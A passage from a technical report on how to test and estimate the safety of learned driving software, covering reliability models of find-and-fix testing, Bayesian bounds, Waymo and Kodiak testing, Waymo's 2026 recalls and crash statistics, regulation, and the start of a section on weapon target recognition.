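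Their alternative, developed at Bosch, is to generate the video. A conventional simulator moves the vehicles and projects their outlines and the road markings into each of seven camera views. A neural network then turns these projections into realistic pictures at 10.85 frames a second per camera, slightly faster than the cameras' own rate of 10. The system can also repair damaged splatting images. Companies that run driverless cars have similar simulators.

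Because a conventional simulator keeps track of the positions, the tester knows where every vehicle is supposed to be. But the generated images don't follow those positions exactly. The test car's own path was off by an average of 7.02 metres in the real-time version and 4.90 metres in a slower version with sharper images. Errors of that size would matter in a test where the required gap is 2.5 metres.

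Jiang and colleagues mostly judge their video by how closely it resembles real recordings and how stable it is over time. Safaei and colleagues found that realistic appearance was a poor guide to whether a network relied on the same evidence in generated images as in real ones, though they tested single images from other generators. To estimate a crash rate from generated video, a developer would also need to show that a detector misses the same objects in the video as on the road, and for just as long.

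## A model of what finding and fixing failures leaves behind

Even if a simulator reproduced the road faithfully, and engineers repaired the failures testers found with it, the manufacturer would still need to know how much risk remained. Zhao and colleagues study this with a small model they adapted from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998).

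In its simplest form, the car has one failure region, a set of failing scenarios that a single repair would remove. A scenario drawn from the base distribution falls in this region with probability q, so q is also the car's failure probability. The testers run t scenarios. If any of them fails, the engineers repair the whole region and the failure probability drops to zero. Otherwise it stays at q. With random scenarios, the chance that all t miss the region is (1 − q)^t, so on average

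remaining failure probability = q(1 − q)^t.

In a targeted search, each test hits the region with some other probability d, the detection rate, and the average becomes

remaining failure probability = q(1 − d)^t.

Here are three cases with q = 0.000001:

| Testing | Chance of missing the region | Average remaining failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| One million random scenarios | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
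| 10,000 targeted tests, d = 0.001 | 0.0045% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 targeted tests, d = 0 | 100% | 10⁻⁶ |

Random testing would need about ten million scenarios to match the middle row, so the targeted search is more efficient even if each of its tests takes several hundred times as much computation. In the last row, the region lies outside the search space. For example, if the search varies the traffic but not the height of the sun, no number of tests would find a failure that occurs only when the sun is low.

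In this model, random testing removes all the risk in 63 cases out of 100 and none of it in the other 37. The averages can therefore mislead, because no car ends up with 37% of its original risk. If the region exists and all the tests pass, nobody has repaired anything and the failure probability is still q.

Testers don't know d either. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that their search can reach the region, with d = 0.001, and a 10% chance that it can't. After 10,000 tests, about 10% of the risk remains on average, and ten million more tests of the same kind would barely change that. Random testing reduces the remaining risk to 10% after 2.3 million scenarios, and more scenarios reduce it further.

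### Why neither approach always wins

Some failures can occur in any type of scenario. A detector might miss people in dark clothes at junctions, on motorways and in car parks. If a test is equally likely to reveal the failure in every type of scenario, sorting scenarios into types doesn't help, and the targeted search does better only if d is greater than q.

Other failures occur in only one type. For this case, Zhao and colleagues assume that testers divide their tests equally among n scenario types. Within the type that contains the failure, they assume a test is as likely to hit the failure region as real driving of that type would be. The detection rate there is q/P, where P is the type's share of real driving. With q = 0.000001 again, 100 types and a million tests, each type gets 10,000 tests:

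| Share of real driving in the failing type | Detection rate in that type | Risk left by equal testing | Risk left by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0045% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 90% | 37% |
| Type missing from the testers' list | 0 | 100% | 37% |

Equal testing works better than random sampling when the failing type makes up less than 1/n of real driving, because it then gives that type more tests. When the failing type is common, equal testing runs most of its tests on other types.

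Real systems have many failure regions, and the model adds up q(1 − d)^t for each of them. Frankl and colleagues use the model to describe the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures while the main risk remains. In their example, a program has one large failure region with a probability of 0.01 and five small ones with 0.001 each. The tester has six tests and wants to bring the total probability down from 0.015 to 0.01 or less, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones.

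The targeted strategies run one test in each of six categories, and each category contains one failure region. The test aimed at the large region has only a 1% chance of hitting it.

| Strategy | Chance of finding any failure | Average remaining failure probability | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six random tests | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Targeted, finds each small region 100% of the time | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
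| Targeted, finds each small region 70% of the time | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Targeted, finds each small region 50% of the time | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Targeted, always finds four small regions, finds the fifth 1% of the time | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

(The published table gives an average of 0.0010 for the second strategy. That appears to be a slip, because the large region survives 99% of the time.)

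A tester who finds each small region half the time is less likely to reach the target than one who picks tests at random, even though the first tester has excellent intuition by any normal standard and almost always has a failure to report. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, with six tests and very high failure rates, but it shows how easily a small gap in a search can cancel its advantage.

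Which method is better can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, a program has one large failure region that the targeted search finds easily and 19 small ones that it almost never finds. After 400 tests, the targeted search leaves an average failure probability of 0.00226, against 0.00250 for random testing. The two are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000 tests, random testing leaves 0.0007, against 0.0019 for the targeted search.

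Frankl and colleagues also asked how a tester should divide a fixed total detection rate among several failure regions. With a single test, the tester should give all of it to the region with the highest probability. As the number of tests grows, the tester should spread the total more widely, and in the limit every region should get the same share. By this reasoning, a search that keeps returning to one kind of failure, as adaptive stress testing tends to, is better suited to a small number of tests than a large one.

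### Why many repairs may bring little safety

The best-known evidence on how unequal faults can be comes from Ed Adams of IBM, who studied failure reports for nine of the company's main software products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce the results in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*:

| Average years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
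|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

This also explains why later writers disagree about the number of 5,000-year faults. These faults make up a third of the total, and Zhao and colleagues' figure of over 60% seems to include the 1,580-year faults. Repairing every fault in these two groups, which cause failures least often, would take 61.6% of all the repairs and prevent 2.9% of the failures, while repairing the two groups that cause failures most often would take 1.4% of the repairs and prevent 53.7% of the failures.

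From these figures, Cobb and Mills calculated that the next repair prompted by random testing would improve the average time between failures 21 times as much as one prompted by coverage testing, which tries to run every part of a program. They were promoting a development method that relies on random testing, and they assumed that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. Random testing's advantage also shrinks once the common faults are fixed. Frankl and colleagues note that when failures are already extremely rare, only targeted testing has much chance of finding more.

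Rare faults can also matter a lot if they kill people. A fault that appears once in five thousand years of driving at 25 miles an hour appears about once every 1.1 billion miles. A dozen such faults, each causing a death whenever it appeared, would give a car about the same death rate as human drivers. In the model, a fault's weight depends only on how often it causes a failure, so a manufacturer would need separate calculations for fatal crashes and scraped bumpers.

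Adams's data come from mainframe software of more than 40 years ago, and the split could be quite different for a neural network. But few public data sets could replace them. A post in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, points out that most fault records don't include how much people used the software, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

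The number of failures found is an unreliable guide even to where the remaining ones are. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble in use. Testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and neglected others, but the researchers had no data on testing effort to confirm this.

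### Incomplete and harmful repairs

The model assumes that every repair removes the whole failure region and adds no new failures. Frankl and colleagues build this into their definitions by defining a failure region as the set of failing scenarios that a particular successful change removes. They avoid the word "fault" because two programmers may repair the same failure in different ways and so remove different sets of failing scenarios.

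A repair often leaves part of the fault in place. If testers find that a system misses a pedestrian at a junction, engineers may add junction scenes to the training data, but the system may still miss pedestrians in car parks. Other repairs introduce new faults, a problem the National Academies note in US defence software. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts at repair.

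The model can allow for both problems. Let s be the share of the region that a repair removes, and r the average probability of the new failures it adds. The repair lowers the risk on average only if

r < s × q.

With q = 0.000001 and a repair that is 80% complete, r has to be below 0.0000008 for the repair to help on average. Suppose that 19 repairs in 20 add nothing, and the twentieth adds a new failure region with a probability of 0.0001. Then r is 0.000005, and the car's average failure probability rises about fivefold, from 0.000001 to 0.0000052, even though 19 repairs in 20 make it safer. The rarer the original failure, the less harm a repair can do before it stops being worthwhile.

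This is probably the model's weakest assumption for learned perception, because retraining affects the whole network. Under the model, the warehouse robot's retraining counts as a complete success, even though it made the robot drive into gaps that were too narrow.

The model also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they or their software notice only half, the effective detection rate is d/2. If the scoring rule treats a kind of failure as good driving, as CARLA's driving score did when SimLingo pushed through parked cars, the rate for that kind may be close to zero.

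### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even with perfect repairs, the formulas can't give a figure for the remaining risk because they depend on q and d, which are unknown. A tester has to infer the failure probability from evidence. Random tests without a failure give the 3/n bound, which doesn't account for anything else people know about the car. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests begin.

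*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* argues that it is impractical to ask an assessor for so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs, such as the probability that the system never fails. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

In a simple version, an assessor believes with probability c that a car's rate of fatal crashes is zero, and has no opinion about how the remaining 1 − c is distributed. The aim is to show that the rate is at most b per mile. The least favourable prior puts all of the remaining probability just above b. A car with that rate is too dangerous to accept, but it is more likely than any worse car to complete t miles without a death. After t such miles, Bayes' rule gives

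confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − b)^t).

With b set to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence takes the following distances:

| Prior belief that the rate is zero | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The standard calculation requires 275 million miles of driving. An assessor who starts with a 50% belief needs almost as many, and one who starts with a 10% belief needs more. An assessor who starts at 95% is already confident enough and needs no driving. Only an initial belief somewhat below 95% greatly reduces the mileage and still leaves some driving to do.

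A rate of exactly zero is implausible for a car that shares the road with human drivers. The assessor could instead be 90% sure that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. This raises the requirement only slightly, from 69 to 76 million miles, but justifying the 90% is a harder problem.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could usually justify such a strong prior. One possible source of such a prior is the developer's record. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer started with no view of the method, the chance that the next attempt also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. No car maker has eight earlier driverless cars with proven death rates, and proving each one would have required the same enormous mileage.

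Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. They were no more hopeful about mathematical proofs, which can contain mistakes and which apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings that may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but in their view not dramatically.

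Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about the method, though they agree that finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles is an open problem. They suggest that simulation could eventually help. If testers could show with, say, 95% probability that a car is no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator, existing Bayesian methods could combine the results from both. A targeted search might also support the prior, since a thorough search that finds nothing is some reason for confidence. But its tests can't count towards t, because t must consist of ordinary driving by an unchanged version of the software.

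### When to stop testing

The most common proposal is to stop testing once the tests have covered every item on some list, such as every scenario type or every combination of speed and weather. Zhao and colleagues point out that testers have to divide continuous quantities into arbitrary intervals to make such a list. Fifty tests could cover all five bands of a coarse speed scale but leave most bands of a finer scale empty.

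Full coverage can also leave nearly all the risk in place. In the earlier example with 100 scenario types, one test of each type achieves 100% coverage. If the failure is in a type with a detection rate of 0.001, that test misses it 99.9% of the time. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence, and they place coverage in the second group, but one test per type provides little confidence in this example.

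Another rule is to stop testing when new tests find no new failures. Meeting this rule shows only that the search has run out of failures it can find. The targeted search that got stuck at 0.0019 would have met it with 19 failure regions still in the program.

Testers can also fit a reliability growth model to the times between past failures and stop testing when the failure rate it predicts is low enough. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can't be trusted in advance and are especially doubtful for very reliable software. When Zhao, Strigini and others applied several of them to Waymo's records of human takeovers up to 2019, the results depended on the choice of model.

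A bound on the remaining risk requires random sampling of some kind. Testers can still use scenario types if they know how common each one is. Suppose type i makes up a share Pᵢ of real driving and gets nᵢ tests, drawn at random from the situations of that type that occur in real use. If every test passes, the argument behind the 3/n rule gives

failure probability ≤ 3 × the largest value of Pᵢ/nᵢ,

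with 95% confidence. The worst case is that all the failures are in the type with the fewest tests for its share of driving. With 10,000 tests of each type and one type that makes up 10% of driving, the bound is 0.00003. The same million tests drawn at random from all driving would give 0.000003. Dividing tests equally among types helps to find failures in rare types, but here it makes the bound ten times weaker.

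The list also has to be complete. If 1% of real driving fits none of the types, the testers have no evidence about it, and the bound can't fall below 1% no matter how many tests they run on the rest.

Frankl and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of testing at different stages. They point out that targeted testing can make a system extremely reliable but can't demonstrate that reliability. A developer could therefore find and repair failures for as long as the search remains productive, then freeze the software and run random scenarios to obtain the bound. If the software fails one of those scenarios and the engineers repair it, the count of failure-free scenarios starts again from zero.

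## Robotaxis and driverless trucks in service

Companies with driverless vehicles on public roads must keep updating their software as they fix faults and expand to new cities and types of road. They search for failures before each release, and ordinary trips then expose some of the failures that the search missed. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a good deal about both stages. Kodiak, which makes driving software for trucks, has described its search tool.

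### Waymo's tests before release

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes one of Waymo's main tests. The company collects situations in which another road user suddenly creates a danger, taken from records of human crashes, its own driving and experts' ideas about what else could go wrong. It tests its software in these situations, in simulation or on a closed track, and compares the results with those of NIEON, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, Waymo reported that the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and its own software avoided 75%.

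That is a demanding comparison, since no real driver is always attentive. But the test covers only dangers that have already happened or that someone has thought of, and human crash records contain few examples of mistakes that only software makes.

According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeway driving by creating synthetic scenarios and varying its own car's behaviour, the actions of other drivers and the surroundings. It also worked out freeway protocols with the California Highway Patrol. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data, including for scenes the cars are unlikely ever to record, such as a tornado.

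Outsiders can read about Waymo's testing procedure and see some results from old software, but they can't inspect the full set of scenarios or rerun the tests on a current release. They also can't check whether the software fails as often in the simulator as it does on the road, so they can't estimate the chance that the tests would reveal a particular kind of failure.

### Kodiak's BreakPoint

Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, describes two tools that Kodiak uses together. One is a probabilistic risk assessment, a method borrowed from aerospace and nuclear power. It divides driving into types of scenario and estimates three things for each: how often the truck meets it, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be. Suppose a truck comes across a stalled vehicle once every 5,000 miles and hits it in one encounter out of 20,000. That scenario contributes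 one collision per 100 million miles. (These numbers are invented, as Kodiak doesn't publish its own.)

A fleet can measure how often it meets stalled vehicles by driving. The chance of a collision is much harder to measure, so Kodiak uses a second tool, BreakPoint. BreakPoint adds realistic errors that change over time to the signals passing between parts of the driving software, and searches for errors that lead to a collision in simulation. Kodiak uses the results to estimate the risk from each kind of failure.

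Kodiak says BreakPoint found that the company's perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the road at its industrial sites. Kodiak had never seen this failure in real driving. The search took minutes, and Kodiak estimates that it would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to see the failure once.

The discovery is useful, but the failure isn't especially rare by the standards of road safety. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. A failure that occurred every 50,000 miles would be about ten times as common, though not every misjudged speed ends in a crash. The example shows that BreakPoint can find some failures faster than a test fleet can, but it isn't evidence that the tool can find failures that occur once in 100 million miles.

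As in Warner and colleagues' truck test, the results also depend on how realistic the injected errors are. Kodiak hasn't published its error model, its number of tests or any collision rate. Smith says that missing evidence raises the estimated risk, which is a sensible rule, but outsiders can't see by how much.

BreakPoint partly addresses the changed-system objection. Any Kodiak software developer can run it within minutes to check whether a new feature has introduced a serious failure, though a clean result can't rule one out.

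Kodiak's *The Virtual Road Ahead* describes an earlier case in which a truck on the I-45 freeway in Texas was slow to move over for a car stopping on the shoulder. Engineers had tested the manoeuvre extensively in simulation and on test tracks without catching the problem. The manoeuvre itself worked, but the truck noticed the car late because its perception system made poor use of its long-distance measurements.

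### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent known failure in 2026 involved freeway construction. The main record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the later events.

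| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all the recalled cars that can drive without a human, and freeway trips begin to resume on 25 June |
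| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo releases another update |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, with the final remedy still in development |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The filing lists 13 entries but also refers to "other events", so 13 is a minimum. The November recall covered 4,488 cars, including some with the sixth-generation system.

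The June fix was almost certainly incomplete, since cars entered closed lanes at least 11 more times after it. Waymo seems to have tried three remedies without lasting success: the operational changes in April, the June software and the update of 6 November, which worked for three days.

The June software may still have reduced the risk. There were 13 known entries in the five and a half weeks to 18 May and 11 in a similar period in the autumn, when the recalled fleet was larger. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside Waymo can compare the rates. The June software may also have worked until a later release partly undid it. Either way, this case doesn't fit the model of find-and-fix testing, which assumes perfect repairs.

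The filing attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the closures, which is a perception error. For the Bay Area, it says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and the filing does not show how many of the seven cars made each.

NHTSA's first version of the filing, dated 17 June, listed only planned software improvements and new operating procedures. The amended version of 2 July specifies that Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down helps even when perception is uncertain, and is similar to what Norden and colleagues recommended for openpilot's planner. The November filing again mentions both kinds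 of error, describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The choice of score may also matter, because a closed lane is often empty. A search that scores drives by the gap to other road users would rate driving along one at 65 miles an hour as very safe. To find the failure, testers would need an explicit requirement such as "never cross a line of cones" and a simulator with realistic cones. Whether Waymo's tests had such a requirement isn't public.

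### School buses, floods and hand signals

Other Waymo recalls involved cars that had evidently detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road.

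Waymo's second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

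| Failure | Had the car noticed the hazard? | Probable kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | No | Perception |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | In some cases, perhaps | Perception, planning or both |
| School bus | Yes, it slowed down | Planning, or misreading the stop arm |
| Flooded lane | Yes, it slowed down | Planning |
| Officer's hand signals | Yes, at first | Remembering a signal after losing sight of the officer |

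The last column is an interpretation of short official descriptions, and Waymo's engineers may know better. Still, testing the detector on separate images would probably have missed at least two of these failures. A detector could recognise the officer in every image where the officer is visible and still leave the car with no instruction when a passing van blocks the view. Only a test that keeps running while the view is blocked would reveal the problem.

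The school bus repair may also have failed. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining nearly 3,000 cars to find out, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, Claims Journal reports. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Some situations are hard to write down as requirements. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, describes a "traffic break", in which a California patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Human drivers who have never seen a traffic break generally stay behind the patrol car. A Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get past, even though the company had consulted the same police force about freeway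 driving.

### Tesla in glare and fog

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and requires a human driver to watch the road. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in which the software was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, which can lead to a recall.

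The engineering analysis focuses on the part of the software that should detect when the cameras' visibility is poor. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't do this or didn't warn the driver until just before impact.

This suspected fault occurs earlier in the process than the one behind openpilot's simulated glare crash, in which the networks' outputs did indicate uncertainty. That simulation came five years before the investigation began. It couldn't have predicted how often Teslas would crash in glare, but it identified low sun as a condition worth testing in camera-based cars.

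### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
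| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, while the human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Waymo adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a mile in a busy centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. It also publishes the identifying number of each crash, so other researchers can check which ones it counted (Waymo release notes, 2025).

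Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, but it had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes.

One weak point is the adjustment for human crashes not reported to police. Based on a national estimate, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The company acknowledges that underreporting may vary by city.

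The human benchmark also explains most of the difference in Waymo's results between cities. Waymo's injury crash rates were similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90% and 65%.

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but beating it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the construction zone failures happened. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a freeway comparison would need its own benchmark.

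Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. An outside study, however, supports the general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. The 68% isn't directly comparable with the 82% because it includes crashes without injuries. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the study probably had few miles there. Waymo's own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

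### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate. Chance gives a count of 182 a 95% range of roughly 157 to 210, so the true reduction would be between 79% and 85% if the benchmark were exact. Errors in the benchmark matter more than chance, but the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the gap.

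For serious injuries, the published percentages imply three crashes against an expected 58. The 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. This is still strong evidence, although a few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has a police report confirming the serious injury.

At the average American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if no one dies, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider.

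Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but national death rates also include people killed through no fault of the driver in question. The same kind of calculation gives these upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

With two deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from far below the human average to about twice that average. Waymo would need to drive about 578 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to show that its rate is no higher than the human average. The national average is also a rough comparison for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

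These totals combine many versions of the software. The school bus recall, for instance, covered software released from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November, a period of 11 weeks. Waymo has said that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 11 weeks add up to 44 million miles, and human drivers would be expected to have the following over that distance:

- about 166 injury crashes
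- about nine crashes with a serious injury or a death
- about half a death.

The objection that the system keeps changing is manageable for injuries. At Waymo's usual rate, one version would have about 29 injury crashes in 44 million miles, few enough to show that it was much safer than the human average. Even one week, or about 4 million miles, is informative, since human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about three. But 44 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 6.8 per 100 million miles, a limit more than six times the human average.

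A cumulative figure could also hide a recent decline in safety, but Waymo's figures show no sign that the spring's software made injury crashes more common. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gives the same figure at 220 million. Assuming the benchmark stayed much the same, the reduction over those 50 million miles must have been about 80% to 85%.

All these ranges assume that crashes are independent. That is usually reasonable for human drivers, because one driver's mistake doesn't make others repeat it. But robotaxis share software, and seven of them entered closed lanes in one area on a single day. If a fault like this caused injuries, several crashes could happen together, and the true uncertainty would be greater than calculated.

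### A good record with new failures

A company's cars can have few injury crashes even while it keeps discovering new ways for them to fail. Suppose the software has 100 separate kinds of failure, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles and causes an injury one time in ten. Together they would cause 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet can encounter 100 kinds of rare problem, each occurring once every 100 million miles on average. After 271 million miles, each kind would have occurred 2.7 times on average, but about seven would not have occurred at all. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would then encounter a new kind about once a month. The company would regularly announce new problems even though its cars remained far safer than average drivers.

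Many failures also don't show up in injury statistics. A car that enters a closed lane has made a serious mistake even if the lane is empty and no one is hurt. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, but California's regulators acted without waiting for an injury because the same mistake could hurt road workers if they were in the lane.

New services also introduce failures. Years of driving on city streets gave Waymo little evidence about freeway ramps at night, temporary signs or traffic breaks. The crash record resolves the representativeness objection for the streets and conditions in which the cars already drive often, but it provides much less evidence about a freeway service that is only a year old.

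A recall doesn't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and enter closed lanes. To compare the two, researchers would need the rate of each mistake per mile for both robotaxis and people, and such figures rarely exist for mistakes that don't cause a crash.

### What regulators accept as evidence

No US federal agency approves a driverless car's software before the car enters service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights but not the ability to recognise a closed lane. NHTSA then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, so failures in service are a large part of the evidence.

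A robotaxi company in California needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which approves the roads and conditions in which the company's cars may drive, and from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger trips. The commission approved Waymo for freeways in March 2024. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the department approved a wider set of operating conditions on 21 November 2025. Rivers reports that less than a year later, the department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

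The European Union requires approval in advance. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles bases approval on documents from the manufacturer, an audit of its safety management, and tests on tracks and roads. Manufacturers may use simulation if they can show that their simulator is credible. The regulation suggests, as an example, a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation.

A limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving equals one per 250 million miles at 25 miles an hour, which is about 2.7 times as strict as the American human average. By the 3/n rule, showing through driving alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. No manufacturer can do that before launch, so the case for approval has to rest on simulation, scenario tests and engineering arguments, which depend on assumptions about the base distribution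 and undiscovered failures.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving takes a similar approach for a much wider group of countries. The working party responsible approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. If adopted then, it would normally take effect in early 2027. Each manufacturer would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the company's safety management and check the argument with their own tests. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems, so approval would not depend only on evidence gathered before release.

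## Learned target recognition in weapons

A missile or armed drone with learned target recognition uses a neural network to classify what its camera, radar or heat sensor picks up as a target or something else. Its designers rarely get as much feedback as robotaxi companies, which can correct a wrong assumption about traffic because their cars drive millions of miles a week and any crashes are recorded. The weapon may encounter few real enemy vehicles before a war begins, and when it does encounter them, their crews will be trying to make it fail.

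### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the main American rules on weapon autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Its testing rules cover both.

The directive's current text took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version appears to be public.

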